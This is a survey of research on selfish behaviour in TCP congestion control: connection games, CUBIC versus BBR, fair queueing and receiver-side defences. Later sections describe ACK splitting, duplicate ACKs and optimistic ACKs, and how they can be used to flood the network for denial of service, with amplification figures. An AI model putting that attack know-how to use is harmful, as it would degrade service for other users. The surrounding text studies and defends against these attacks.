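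This explanation is weaker than it looks. The flow had only 0.1 megabits per second, so a gain of 0.3 makes its downloads almost four times as fast. If two flows share the link, the same change takes the defector from 50 megabits per second to 80. Altering the software also takes each user almost no effort once a vendor has made the change for all its customers. Christin and colleagues offer near-rationality only as one possible explanation.

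### The TCP Connection Game

Zhang, Towsley and Gong (2005), in *TCP Connection Game*, kept TCP's rule unchanged and let users choose how many connections to open. Opening several takes no special skill, since download managers such as FlashGet already did it automatically. If all round-trip times are equal, each user's share of the link equals their share of the connections. When two users share a 100-megabit link, one with four connections gets 80 megabits and one with a single connection gets 20.

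The neighbour can get back to 50 by opening four connections too. The first user can then open sixteen and return to 80. If other people have *m* connections open, a user who goes from *n* to *n* + 1 always raises their share, from *n*/(*n* + *m*) to (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for everyone to open as many connections as they can. Reno's timeouts don't deter anyone, because the greedy user's connections are ordinary and have the same loss rate as everyone else's.

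If all users have the same maximum, they end up with the shares they had at the start, and the link still delivers 100 megabits per second. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the damage by how much users have to send to keep the link full. If the network drops a fraction *p* of packets, users have to send *c*/(1 − *p*) to fill a link of capacity *c*. This amount is lowest when each user opens one connection. The price of anarchy, a standard measure of the harm selfish behaviour does to a system, is the amount sent at the equilibrium divided by this minimum.

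Suppose the loss rate *p* is 1% when each user has one connection. If the race to open more connections pushes it to 50%, users send about twice as many packets for the same result. At a loss rate of 99%, they send 99 times as many. Every TCP connection keeps sending something, however bad the losses, so enough connections can push *p* arbitrarily close to 1, and the price of anarchy has no upper limit.

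In a second version of the game, each delivered packet adds 1 to the user's payoff and each packet sent subtracts *β*, a number between 0 and 1. A packet gets through with probability 1 − *p*, so sending is worthwhile only while 1 − *p* is larger than *β*. Users therefore stop adding connections before the loss rate reaches 1 − *β*, and the price of anarchy stays below 1/*β*. Selfish users send at most 1.43 times as much as necessary when *β* is 0.7, and at most 10 times as much when *β* is 0.1.

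Within this bound, two users sharing a 10-megabit link with an RTT of 240 milliseconds and *β* at 0.7 reach equilibrium at about 661 connections each. By the same equations, the network drops about 22% of packets, so the users send about 1.3 packets for each one delivered. The network is still far from collapse, but a third user with a single connection would get less than a thousandth of the link. As the number of users grows, each opens fewer connections, until everyone has just one. A third version of the model penalizes users for the memory and processing that their open connections use. This lowers the number of connections further and gives more of the link to people with more powerful computers.

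Zhang and colleagues thought the bound partly explained why parallel connections had not caused a collapse. They interpreted *β* as either the user's own cost of sending or a sense of social responsibility. On a flat-rate contract that cost is close to zero, so the reassuring result depends mainly on conscience or on a limit like the one Briscoe proposed. In the versions with *β* at or near zero, only the software's maximum stops users from adding connections.

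### Choosing between CUBIC and BBR

In more recent models, players choose between two complete algorithms. *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?* (Mishra, Tiu and Leong, 2022) models websites that choose either CUBIC or BBR to maximize their own throughput. The first version of BBR largely ignores packet loss, so it looks like the aggressive option. Dropbox, YouTube and Spotify all gave better throughput as a reason for adopting it.

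In the model, BBR flows limit how much data they keep in the network, while CUBIC flows fill whatever room is left in the queue and then cut back. The BBR flows behave as one large flow, whose share of the link depends mostly on the size of the queue and hardly at all on how many flows belong to the group. Each new member therefore divides roughly the same amount among more flows. Suppose that the queue can hold three times as much data as the path itself, and that all CUBIC flows cut at the same time, which is close to what Mishra and colleagues saw in experiments. Their equations then give the BBR group half the link. With ten flows on a 100-megabit link, the individual rates are:

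| BBR flows | Each BBR flow | Each CUBIC flow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 7.1 | 16.7 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 50 |

The first site to switch to BBR gains a great deal. Once five have switched, no site gains by changing in either direction, so the equilibrium is a mix of BBR and CUBIC. If nine have switched, some would do better to go back. In the earlier games a sender gained by defecting whatever the others did, but here it gains only while few others defect. The outcome is also harmless by the game's own measure, because at equilibrium every site gets the same 10 megabits it would have had if all had stayed with CUBIC.

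By the same equations, BBR's equilibrium share of flows falls from about 63% when the queue holds twice as much as the path to 34% when it holds ten times as much. An earlier paper, Mishra (2021), also found that the mix of flows depended mainly on the queue's size and only marginally on round-trip times. APNIC's *The game theory behind running CUBIC and BBR on the Internet* (2021) reports that a network with two flows always has a Nash equilibrium.

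Mishra and colleagues predicted that BBR was unlikely to replace CUBIC completely in the near future if throughput was the main consideration. Their model estimated BBR's throughput to within 5% in most realistic conditions, and their experiments confirmed the mixes of BBR and CUBIC it predicted. But the model assumes that all flows have the same round-trip time, that the link is always full, and that routers use plain FIFO queues that can hold at least as much data as the path. They defend the first assumption by arguing that most traffic comes from content delivery networks, which keep copies of popular material close to users.

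In a mailing-list discussion (Taht, 2022), Neal Cardwell, who works on BBR at Google, questioned the paper's focus on long, steady transfers. When short flows keep arriving and causing losses, he wrote, CUBIC cannot recover from one rate cut before the next. On a path with a 30-millisecond RTT and a fair share of 25 megabits per second, CUBIC falls short of its share if such losses come more often than about every two seconds. On a 10-gigabit path with a 100-millisecond RTT, one loss every 40 seconds is enough. According to Cardwell, BBR is meant to withstand such losses and does not aim to beat CUBIC on long transfers. A site could then have good reason to choose BBR even where the model shows no advantage, which would move the equilibrium towards BBR.

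The assumption that rates settle down is also doubtful. *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* (Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid, 2025) found that the two algorithms' bandwidth shares often swing back and forth, and that models without a time dimension, including that of Mishra and colleagues, predicted average shares less accurately than one that tracked the swings. In tests with ten flows, BBR always had more than its proportional share, and its advantage was largest when BBR flows were in the minority. If BBR keeps an advantage in every mix, the last CUBIC site still gains by switching, and the equilibrium is all BBR. The title of an experimental study by Srivastava, Fund and Panwar (2023), *Some of the Internet may be Heading Towards BBR Dominance*, suggests the same outcome for part of the network. The prediction of a mixed population is therefore less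 certain than the finding that BBR's advantage shrinks as it spreads.

### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The TCP Game's prediction that senders will raise *a* without limit depends on long flows, because senders whose transfers end during slow start would gain little by changing *a* or *b*. Opening more connections helps short transfers too. Each connection begins with its own initial window, so four connections can send four times as much as one in the first round trip. Senders in the connection game therefore still have an incentive to open more connections when flows are short, although the exact shares it predicts no longer hold.

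Modeling a single bottleneck may understate the harm of defection. In both the connection game and the simplest model of López and colleagues, the link delivers the same amount however greedy the users are, so neither can produce congestion collapse. Collapse requires duplicate packets, or packets that use one crowded link and are dropped at another. Assuming a single bottleneck therefore affects the size of the damage, but not the incentive to defect.

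Extreme equilibria become less likely if people care about more than throughput. Someone who opened 661 connections would also lose 22% of the packets in a video call over the same link. Even a modest penalty for sending limits a loss that would otherwise be unlimited. BBR's prospects are also hard to predict if people have other priorities, because a site that values steady performance under random loss may choose differently from one that wants the highest average rate. In the talk slides for *Conjecture*, Mishra (2021) conceded that the Internet "does not follow economic game theory" and left open what happens with many flows, multi-hop paths and active queue management.

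The least realistic assumption in the TCP Game is that players freely choose *a* and *b*. Few people have ever set these parameters, which come with the operating system, so in practice the players are a small number of vendors and large website operators. Their incentives differ from those of individual senders, because a vendor's customers also compete with each other. Under the formula for SACK, if a vendor controls one flow in ten and raises its *a* from 1 to 4, that flow's share rises from 10% to 31%. If the vendor controls five of the ten and raises *a* for all five, each gets only 16%. If it controls all ten, it gains nothing and its customers suffer the extra packet losses. Nagle expected cooperation to hold among small numbers of players, and the number of operating system vendors has stayed small. However, any application can choose how many connections to open without asking the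 vendor.

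## Queue designs that take the decision away from the sender

In the games described so far, a sender can usually get a larger share by sending more, because the router does not distinguish between senders. Nagle proposed that routers serve senders in turn, which removes that advantage.

### Serving senders in turn

In Nagle's design, the router keeps a separate queue for each computer that sends through it. It takes one packet from each queue in turn and skips the empty ones. A computer that sends too fast only makes its own queue longer, so its packets wait while other computers' packets go out as usual. If memory runs out, the router drops the last packet in the longest queue. Nagle worked out that under this design a computer does best by keeping exactly one packet waiting at each router, because it then never misses a turn and its packets have the shortest delay.

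Taking one packet from each queue favours senders with large packets. Demers, Keshav and Shenker (1989), in *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm*, corrected this. Ideally, the router would send one bit from each flow in turn. Real links carry whole packets, so the router works out when each packet would have finished under the ideal scheme and sends packets in that order:

1. The router keeps count of how many rounds the bit-by-bit rotation would have completed.
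2. When a packet arrives, its starting number is either the current round or the finishing number of the same flow's previous packet, whichever is higher.
3. The router adds the packet's length to get its finishing number.
4. Whenever the link is free, the router sends the waiting packet with the lowest finishing number.

Suppose flow A sends packets of 1,500 bytes, flow B sends packets of 500, and the router counts rounds in bytes. If both flows start at zero, A's packets get the finishing numbers 1,500, 3,000 and 4,500, and B's get 500, 1,000 and 1,500. The router therefore sends three of B's packets for each of A's, and both flows get the same bandwidth. If A sends a hundred packets at once, the last one gets the number 150,000. A packet from B that arrives in round 2,000, when B has no other packets waiting, gets the number 2,500 and goes out before almost all of A's backlog.

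Over time, fair queueing gives every flow its max-min fair share. Suppose three users, with one flow each, share a link of 100 megabits per second and try to send at 10, 30 and 1,000 megabits per second. In a FIFO queue, if none of them slows down, they get about 1, 3 and 96. With fair queueing, they get 10, 30 and 60. The third user would get the same 60 by sending at 60 or at 2,000, because the queue drops the excess packets.

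Demers and colleagues simulated a source with no congestion control that sent at twice the speed of the link, alongside a file transfer and an interactive session. With a FIFO queue, the aggressive source shut out the other two almost completely. With fair queueing, the other two got their fair shares and the aggressive source got much less than its own, because the algorithm does not lower a flow's finishing numbers when the router drops its packets. Dropped packets therefore count against the flow's share as if they had been sent.

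In another simulation, two file transfers used Jacobson and Karels's congestion control, which slows the sender when the network is congested, and two used an older method with a fixed window. The transfers that slowed down got less bandwidth than the others with a FIFO queue, but more with fair queueing.

But senders still need congestion control. When Demers and colleagues overloaded a router with six file transfers that used fixed windows, fair queueing left useful throughput 12% below the optimum because the senders kept losing packets and resending them. Excess packets can also reduce other senders' throughput if they cross a second bottleneck. In the earlier example, A's packets cross a 10-megabit link shared with B and then a 1-megabit link. Fair queueing would still let A take 5 megabits of the first link and lose 4 of them at the second. This would leave B with 5 megabits when it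 could have had 9, with no gain for A.

### Shenker's result

In *Making Greed Work in Networks*, Shenker asked which queueing rules produce good outcomes when every user is selfish. In his model, users send random streams of packets through one switch. Each user wants a high sending rate and few packets waiting in the queue, but users can weigh the two differently, and the switch has no information about their preferences. Each user adjusts its own rate until no further change helps.

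With a FIFO queue, the average number of packets that user *i* has in the switch is

*r*ᵢ / (1 − sum of all users' rates)

where *r*ᵢ is the user's rate as a fraction of capacity. Everyone's queue therefore grows when anyone sends more. Shenker compared this with a rule called Fair Share, under which a user's queue is as long as it would be if every heavier sender had sent at that user's own rate. Suppose A sends at 20% of capacity and B goes from 20% to 70%:

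| | A's packets in the switch | B's packets in the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 20%, either rule | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| B at 70%, FIFO | 2 | 7 |
| B at 70%, Fair Share | 0.33 | 8.67 |

The total is 9 packets under either rule when B sends at 70%, but under Fair Share the whole increase falls on B.

This changes how much selfish users send. Suppose each of ten users values its rate minus a quarter of its queue. Under FIFO, they settle at a total load of 69%, with 2.3 packets in the switch. Under Fair Share, they settle at 50% with one packet, and all ten are better off by their own measure.

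Shenker proved that Fair Share always has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and that users can reach it by trial and error. No user at the equilibrium would prefer another's combination of rate and queue. A user gains nothing by choosing a rate first and anticipating how the others will respond. Whatever the others send, a user's queue is never longer than it would be if everyone sent at that user's rate. FIFO guarantees none of these properties. Among rules that meet certain mathematical conditions, as most familiar queueing methods do, Fair Share is the only one that guarantees any of them.

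Shenker also proved that no rule in that class can guarantee an efficient equilibrium, meaning one where nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off. Fair Share reaches an efficient equilibrium when all users have the same preferences, as in the example of ten users, but not in general.

The theorems do not apply directly to real routers. They cover a single switch with random arrivals. Shenker said that Fair Share and fair queueing come from the same intuition, but he claimed no mathematical link between them. He expected most of the results to carry over to networks of switches if the traffic leaving each switch is treated as approximately random, but the fairness result does not carry over. The theorems still give a precise reason to expect that separating users will remove most of the incentive to defect.

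### What counts as one sender

Shenker regarded opening several TCP connections at once as a form of cheating. Fair queueing prevents it only if the router counts all of a user's connections together. Suppose the router in the 100-megabit example counts flows, and the user who wants 1,000 splits the traffic into four, making six flows in total. The user who wants 10 still gets 10, and the other five flows share the remaining 90, at 18 each. The three users now get 10, 18 and 72 instead of 10, 30 and 60. If the greedy user opened 98 flows, they would get 98, and the others would get 1 each.

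Demers and colleagues considered several units that a router could count, and found a weakness in each:

| Unit | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Program or connection | Users can start more of them |
| Source computer | Busy file servers get too little |
| Destination computer | A stranger can use up the receiver's share with unwanted packets |
| Pair of source and destination | A malicious source can send to many destinations |

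They chose source-destination pairs as the best compromise. A source that sends junk to many destinations gains nothing useful, but it can still deprive others of bandwidth. Nagle had pointed out that counting source computers also has a weakness, because an attacker can forge many source addresses and pass for many computers. He treated this as a security problem, since it would not happen by accident.

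Some critics objected that a mail or file server needs more than an equal share. Demers and colleagues replied that FIFO queues already gave a well-behaved server only one share per stream, and that a server could get more only by opening extra streams, which nothing controlled. A router could instead give some source-destination pairs several turns per round. Demers and colleagues thought the hard part would be the politics of deciding which pairs get the extra turns.

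### Cheaper ways to restrain a sender

Fair queueing requires the router to keep a queue and a finishing number for every active flow. In *CHOKe*, Pan, Prabhakar and Psounis proposed a rule that works with a single FIFO queue and no per-flow records. Once the average queue length passes a threshold, the router compares each arriving packet with one chosen at random from the queue. If both belong to the same flow, it drops both. Otherwise it keeps the queued packet and drops the new one with a probability that rises with the average queue length. A flow that sends heavily triggers more comparisons and also has more packets in the queue to match, so its losses rise faster than its sending rate.

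Pan and colleagues simulated 32 TCP flows sharing a link of 1 megabit per second with one sender that transmitted at 2 megabits per second and never slowed down. With ordinary queues, this sender took over 95% of the link. CHOKe cut its share to about 25%, and the TCP flows' combined throughput rose from 50 to 750 kilobits per second. The protection is partial, because the aggressive sender still got about 250 kilobits per second, while an equal share would have been 30.

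Sending even faster does not help. Tang, Wang and Low (2004), in *Understanding CHOKe*, proved that with many TCP flows, an unresponsive flow can get at most 1/(*e* + 1) of the link, or 26.9%. It reaches this maximum when it sends slightly faster than the link can carry, and its share falls towards zero as it speeds up further. A packet in the queue risks a match each time another packet from its flow arrives, so if the flow sends very fast, hardly any of its packets reach the front.

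Several aggressive flows can defeat the basic version of CHOKe. When Pan and colleagues added five, each made up only about 20% of the queue. Matches between arriving and queued packets became too rare to hold these flows back, and the TCP flows got almost no bandwidth. A greedy user could presumably do the same by splitting one transfer into five. Pan and colleagues restored the protection by comparing each arriving packet with several queued ones. The number of comparisons rises with the queue length, so the router does not need a count of the aggressive flows.

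Internet providers can avoid the problem of defining a flow by limiting each customer. *Principles for Internet Congestion Management* (Brown, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2024) says that providers typically hold customers to their contracted speed, whether or not the network is congested. A common method is the token bucket, in which the customer earns credit at the contracted rate, up to some maximum, and each packet uses credit equal to its size. When the credit runs out, a policer drops further packets, while a shaper queues them until enough credit builds up. Splitting a transfer into more flows doesn't raise the limit, because all of them draw on the same credit.

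A fixed limit does not adjust to other customers' use. If a provider held the greedy user in the 100-megabit example to 60, the three would get 10, 30 and 60, as with fair queueing. But if the other two went offline, the limit would leave 40 megabits idle, while fair queueing would give the remaining user the whole link. Limits also fail to protect anyone when they add up to more than the link can carry. If 50 customers with limits of 50 megabits each share a link of 1,000, their limits total 2,500, and at busy times whoever sends most again gets the largest share of a FIFO queue.

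Cloud companies face a similar problem, because their customers (tenants) install their own operating systems and so choose their own stacks. The company does not have to trust these stacks, because each tenant's packets pass through the hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual computers on one machine. A hypervisor can follow a connection's packets and ACKs, calculate the window that a standard algorithm would allow, and write it into the ACKs as the receiver's limit. TCP senders normally respect that limit, so an aggressive stack slows down without any change to its software. If it ignores the limit, the hypervisor can drop the excess packets. This method does not work with newer protocols such as QUIC, which encrypt their ACKs, but the hypervisor can still cap a tenant's total rate.

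A cloud company can also divide capacity by tenant. *On the Future of Congestion Control for the Public Internet* (Brown, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2020) describes FairCloud, which gives tenants or flows their own shares of a congested link. This is easier in a datacenter, where one company controls the equipment along the whole path, than on the public Internet.

### Shares that follow payment

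Recursive Congestion Shares, proposed by Brown and colleagues in 2024, tries to give the whole Internet a unit for sharing bandwidth that users cannot multiply at will. It aims to keep a sender's choice of congestion control algorithm from affecting its share of the bandwidth or anyone else's. Algorithms would still have to find the available capacity and keep delays short. Fair queueing between flows already achieves this aim, but Brown and colleagues agree with Briscoe that equal shares for flows make no economic sense, since customers pay for access to a network and not for flows.

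Under their scheme, each customer's contract includes a weight, called a congestion share, which matters only when a link is full. A provider that buys access from a larger network has a weight there too. Suppose network A and a company, Z, both send through network B, which has a congested link of 100 megabits per second. A's weight is 3 and Z's is 1, so A's traffic gets 75 and Z's gets 25. A has two customers, X with a weight of 2 and Y with a weight of 1, so X gets 50 of A's 75 and Y gets 25. If Y switches to a more aggressive algorithm or opens nine connections, it still gets 25, because it has to buy a larger share to get more. X and Y each decide how to divide their own share among their own programs.

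The weights on each part of a packet's path depend on who pays for it. A packet typically travels up from a customer to its provider, perhaps on to a larger provider, and then down to the receiver. The sender's contracts determine the weights on the way up, and the receiver's contracts determine them on the way down. A video company therefore cannot pay a household's provider to crowd out its rivals' traffic on the household's line.

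The 2020 version of the scheme used only the most recent network's weights. In the example, B would have treated all of A's traffic as a single block, and whichever of X and Y sent more aggressively would have got more of the 75. The 2024 version fixes this by nesting X's and Y's weights inside A's.

Brown and colleagues first tested the scheme as a game. They generated 18,723 random networks with 40 senders each and looked for cases where a sender could gain by committing to a rate and letting the others adjust to it. Only 68 of the 748,920 senders could, and the average gain from trying was 0.011%. In 2,897 networks modelled on real commercial relationships between providers, no sender could gain. The link speeds and weights in these networks were also random, because the data did not include them.

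In this game, senders never choose a rate that causes persistent losses. Brown and colleagues call an algorithm "reasonable" if it uses the available bandwidth without such losses, and they promise equal treatment only to reasonable algorithms. They include the condition partly to rule out packets that use capacity on one link and are then dropped at another. The game therefore shows that clever senders gain almost nothing, but it does not test how much a sender could harm others by causing persistent losses.

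They then ran real implementations of Reno, CUBIC and BBR on ten emulated networks, assigning the algorithms to senders at random. With FIFO queues, bandwidth differed by 28 megabits per second between the 5th and 95th percentiles. In one network, some senders got almost nothing while another got up to 15 times its allotment. With Recursive Congestion Shares, the choice of algorithm made little difference and senders got close to their allotted bandwidth. The choice also made little difference with ordinary fair queueing, but the shares were often far from those the contracts implied. Recursive Congestion Shares therefore improves on fair queueing only if one accepts that shares should follow contracts.

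Sending in bursts did not help either. A group of senders whose average rate was 50% above its allotment ended up within 2% of that allotment.

### Cost and incentives

Pan and colleagues thought fair queueing was too expensive to deploy widely because routers would have to keep track of every flow. They noted that a simpler version, which uses a formula to assign flows to a limited number of queues, still needs 1,000 to 2,000 queues in a typical router to approximate fair queueing. In 1989, Demers and colleagues said they did not know whether routers could run fair queueing at the speed of optical fibre, or whether it would be affordable.

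The technical objection has since weakened. According to the 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues, newer designs can separate flows without a queue for each one, and one of them uses a single FIFO queue in core routers. In its pure form, Recursive Congestion Shares would still need a lot of memory, because a router would have to store a weight for each of millions of customers. Brown and colleagues say a router could keep records only for customers whose traffic is currently being held back, which they expect to be few. A manufacturer also told them that it would soon sell routers with nearly half a million queues. But their prototype runs in software, and they have not tested either way of saving memory at Internet scale.

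Floyd and Allman worried that people with more money could crowd out people with less, and basing shares on payment raises that concern again. Brown and colleagues accept that weights strictly proportional to fees would be unfair, and suggest that operators set a minimum and a maximum. They also concede that their scheme violates the strictest form of network neutrality, which forbids routers to treat packets differently. It satisfies looser versions that allow differences based on what customers pay, as long as no application or service gets an advantage. These replies depend on operators or regulators choosing sensible limits, since the mechanism doesn't require any.

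Providers also need a reason to install such a system. Nagle's design was useful at a single congested point, such as the entrance to a large network, but he did not claim that it made the whole network fair. Brown and colleagues argue that a provider could begin alone by selling larger congestion shares to its own customers, and that neighbouring networks could then agree to honour each other's shares. They tested this on a path through four networks. With none taking part, the chosen sender's bandwidth typically differed by 51% from what it would have been if every network had adopted the scheme. The difference fell to 17% with one network taking part and to 7% with all four. Other senders benefited less reliably. Even with all four networks taking part, some senders elsewhere were off by 192% or more, many of them on paths that did not cross a participating network.

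The commercial argument is less convincing than these results. Brown and colleagues expect few customers to need records at any one time because congestion between networks is rare, but that also makes a larger share during congestion less valuable to buy. In 2020 they pointed out that customers cannot check how a network treats them relative to others, so a buyer would have to take the provider's word for it. In the 2024 paper they expect critics to call the idea unnecessary, untested and impractical, and "willingly plead guilty on all counts". They present it as an answer to a conceptual question they consider unresolved since Nagle's 1985 paper: how to make a sender's bandwidth independent of its algorithm and still consistent with the Internet's commercial arrangements.

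## Experiments with receivers that misreport what they received

Most routers do not use fair queueing, so someone downloading a file can benefit if the server sends faster than TCP congestion control allows. The downloader cannot change the server's software, but can send misleading ACKs that make a compliant server send too fast without its owner knowing.

In *TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver*, Savage, Cardwell and colleagues (1999) altered only the receiving computer, making it misreport what it had received, and found that it could make a standard sender transmit arbitrarily fast. The fault lay in the IETF's rules for senders, so even a server that followed them was vulnerable.

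### Splitting, repeating and early acknowledgement

TCP numbers data by the byte, so a receiver can split its ACK for a packet of 1,500 bytes into ten ACKs for 150 bytes each. Over three round trips of slow start, the window then grows from 1 packet to 11, 121 and 1,331, instead of 2, 4 and 8. None of these ACKs is strictly false, because the receiver does have the bytes it acknowledges.

A receiver can also send the same ACK many times. After the third duplicate, the sender halves its window, then enlarges it by one packet for every duplicate, because each should mean that a packet has left the network. The sender cannot check whether a packet actually caused the duplicate. Suppose the window is 10 packets and the receiver sends 50 false duplicates. The sender cuts its window to 5 and then adds 50, so it can have 55 packets in the network. The window returns to 5 when the receiver acknowledges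 the supposedly missing packet, but the receiver can then send more false duplicates.

Early ACKs, also known as optimistic ACKs, acknowledge data that is still on its way. The sender measures the RTT as the time between sending a packet and receiving its ACK, which works only if the receiver waits for the packet to arrive before acknowledging it. If the true RTT is 100 milliseconds and the ACKs come back after 50, the sender transmits twice as much per second with the same window, and also enlarges the window twice as often. Early ACKs hide losses too, so the sender does not halve its window when packets are lost.

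If a receiver acknowledges a packet that the network dropped, the sender can't retransmit it, because senders discard data once they have an ACK for it. *A TCP Test to Allow Senders to Identify Receiver Non-Compliance*, an IETF draft by Moncaster, Briscoe and Jacquet (2014), points out that this may not matter much to the receiver. Audio and video can tolerate gaps, and a web client can request the missing part of a file over another connection.

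Savage and colleagues needed very little code for any of these tricks:

| Trick | Assumption it exploits | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting ACKs | Each ACK covers a whole packet | 24 |
| Repeating ACKs | Each duplicate means that another packet has arrived | 11 |
| Sending ACKs early | An ACK cannot come back in less than one round trip | 45 |

Moncaster and colleagues report that acknowledging data before it arrived halved the time of a web download over a real network, even though the receiver was fairly conservative about how far ahead it acknowledged.

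Savage and colleagues also tested the three tricks against nine server systems, and the tricks failed in only three of the 27 combinations. A server's software can happen to block a trick. Splitting ACKs doesn't help the receiver if the server enlarges its window only after an ACK for a whole packet, and repeating them doesn't help if the server adds no packets for duplicates during recovery. Early ACKs are less likely to be blocked by chance, because the ACK is the server's only evidence that a packet has arrived.

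### Making the receiver prove receipt

To stop receivers from acknowledging packets before they arrive or hiding losses, Savage and colleagues proposed that receivers prove what they have received. The sender would put a random number, called a nonce, in each packet. With every ACK, the receiver would return the sum of all the nonces up to that point.

Suppose the sum of the nonces stands at 125 and the next two packets carry the nonces 19 and 5, but only the second packet arrives. To hide the loss by acknowledging both packets, the receiver must return 149. It never saw the 19, so it has to guess. It would also have to guess if it acknowledged a packet before receiving it. If the receiver had to return only the latest packet's nonce, it could answer 5 and hide the loss.

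Savage and colleagues concluded that their modified TCP would eliminate the incentive to cheat, because misbehaving could only slow a receiver's own download. But the scheme depends on receivers returning the sums, and existing receivers had no software to do so. A server that required the sums would have turned away every existing client. If it made an exception for old software, a dishonest receiver could pretend to be running that software.

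Changing only the sender is much easier, and it is enough to stop ACK splitting. In *TCP Congestion Control with Appropriate Byte Counting (ABC)*, Allman (2003) proposed counting acknowledged bytes instead of ACKs, which the IETF's 2009 standard recommends. Allman noted that this can make senders transmit larger bursts in some cases. For repeated ACKs, the 2009 standard suggested a nonce, but according to *T-RACKs* (2021), a proposal for faster recovery from losses in datacenters, real systems did not adopt it because it requires extra header fields.

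The IETF also tried a nonce with less overhead, for networks that use Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN). With ECN, a router can signal congestion by marking a packet instead of dropping it. The receiver is supposed to report the mark so that the sender slows down. A receiver that doesn't report marks gets a faster download without losing any data.

*Robust Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) Signaling with Nonces* (Spring, Wetherall and Ely, 2003) describes how a sender can detect a receiver that hides congestion marks. A sender has two codes for telling routers that it supports ECN, one standing for 0 and the other for 1, and it picks one at random for each packet. A router that marks the packet overwrites the code. The receiver must report whether the sum so far is odd or even, so to hide a mark it has to guess the missing digit. Each guess has a 50% chance of being right, and a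 receiver that hides five marks in separate ACKs has about a 3% chance of escaping detection. The sender can use the same check to detect hidden losses and ACKs sent before the data arrives.

Returning the sum was optional for receivers, so dishonest ones could again evade the check by not returning it. Spring and colleagues suggested that senders could slow down connections to receivers that did not return the sum, or stop using ECN with them. Moncaster and colleagues replied that this would punish almost everyone, because hardly any receiver supported the nonce.

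The IETF eventually abandoned the nonce. *Relaxing Restrictions on Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) Experimentation* (Black, 2018) cites a study that used 2014 data on the million most popular web servers. Of the 581,711 tested over IPv4, the older Internet addressing system, none used both codes, which would have suggested they were using the nonce. Over the newer IPv6, four of 17,028 did, possibly because of faulty equipment along the path. The RFC Editor's *Moved to Historic* (2017) notice retired the nonce that November, and Black's document released the second code for other experiments.

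Moncaster and colleagues concluded from these failures that any check on receivers should require only what TCP already requires of them, because a dishonest receiver will not cooperate with anything extra. They also thought a receiver should not be able to tell when a server is testing it, since it could then cheat whenever it was not being tested.

### Using false reports to flood the network

Savage and colleagues were mainly concerned with users who want faster downloads. *Misbehaving TCP Receivers Can Cause Internet-Wide Congestion Collapse* (Sherwood, Bhattacharjee and Braud, 2005) considers an attacker who does not want the data. This attacker requests large files from many servers and sends ACKs on schedule, whether or not anything arrives. Each server speeds up as it would on a fast, empty path. Most of the packets never reach the attacker, but they fill the links near the servers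 and along the way.

The attack needs little bandwidth from the attacker because ACKs are small. An ACK takes 40 bytes and can acknowledge a whole window, which is normally up to 65,535 bytes. With 1,460 bytes of data per packet, the servers could send up to 1,683 bytes for every byte the attacker sends. A TCP option allows windows up to 16,384 times larger. Sherwood and colleagues gave a worst case of 32.5 million bytes per byte sent when that option is combined with very small packets, whose headers add to the traffic. Their formula gives about 39 million for the settings they list, but the difference hardly affects the argument.

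Sherwood and colleagues compared these figures with the Slammer worm of 2003, which generated about 31 gigabytes of traffic per second at its peak and made many access links unusable. They calculated that five attackers on 45-megabit lines could match that with typical TCP settings, and that one attacker on a telephone modem could exceed it with the worst-case settings. They argued that a large group of attackers could cause lasting congestion collapse across much of the Internet. But they could not estimate how many attackers this would take, and Slammer had not brought down the core of the network.

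These figures are upper limits. They assume that the attacker can find enough servers with spare capacity and keep its ACKs synchronized with what each one sends. In a simulation of one attacker on a 1.5-megabit line and 512 servers on 100-megabit lines, the traffic reached 99.9% of the predicted maximum after 73 seconds. Real servers are harder to exploit, because the attacker has to guess which packets each server has already sent. A server ignores an ACK for data it has not sent yet, so if the attacker gets ahead, the transfer stops until the server's timer runs out, and recovery can take a second or more.

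Sherwood and colleagues then attacked real machines, one at a time. For each byte the attacker sent, a server running Windows XP sent 41 bytes, one running Mac OS X sent 52, one running Solaris sent 202 and one running Linux sent 252. Even the Linux result was less than a fifth of the theoretical maximum.

They also measured the harm to an honest client that was downloading a 100-megabyte file from a server with a 10-megabit connection:

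| Attacker | Average download time | Compared with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 seconds | 1 |
| Across the Internet, on a home DSL line | 780 seconds | 8.75 times as long |
| On the same local network as the server | 1,552 seconds | 17.4 times as long |

The attacker on the DSL line was a 100-megahertz Pentium that could upload only 128 kilobits per second, so the experiment is direct evidence that a weak computer can make a server almost useless to other people. Sherwood and colleagues used calculation and simulation to predict a wider collapse, because they thought it irresponsible, and possibly illegal, to test many attackers or many servers on the open Internet. Even their small tests led network operators to block one author's home address, but the attack continued because outgoing ACKs still got through.

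The attacking receiver is hard to identify. *Efficient Defence against Misbehaving TCP Receiver DoS Attacks* (2008) points out that the sender has no indication that its traffic is causing congestion. From near the server, the attack looks like a fast, healthy download. Capping each client's share of a server's bandwidth does not help much either, because an attacker can use more servers. If every server caps each client at a tenth of its bandwidth, the attacker needs ten times as many servers.

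### Tests that a server can run alone

Sherwood and colleagues proposed a defence that needs no new software on the client. The server occasionally holds back a randomly chosen packet and sends the rest of the window. A compliant receiver responds to the gap by repeating its last ACK. The server then sends the missing packet without cutting its window, because congestion did not cause the gap. A receiver that misreports cannot distinguish a packet the server held back from one a router dropped. If it acknowledges the missing packet, the server closes the connection.

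The test also detects a receiver that ignores gaps and acknowledges whatever data arrives. This receiver never acknowledges data the server hasn't sent, so a server that checks only for such ACKs would miss it.

The test slowed honest clients only slightly. When the server held back a packet once every 100 to 200 ACKs, the 100-megabyte download took 89.17 seconds instead of 89.14. When it did so every 10 to 20 ACKs, the download took 89.62 seconds. However, some data arrives one round trip late, which Moncaster and colleagues thought could harm delay-sensitive applications. They also objected that the test works properly only with SACK, because without it the server cannot determine whether duplicate ACKs come only from the packet it held back or also from a real loss.

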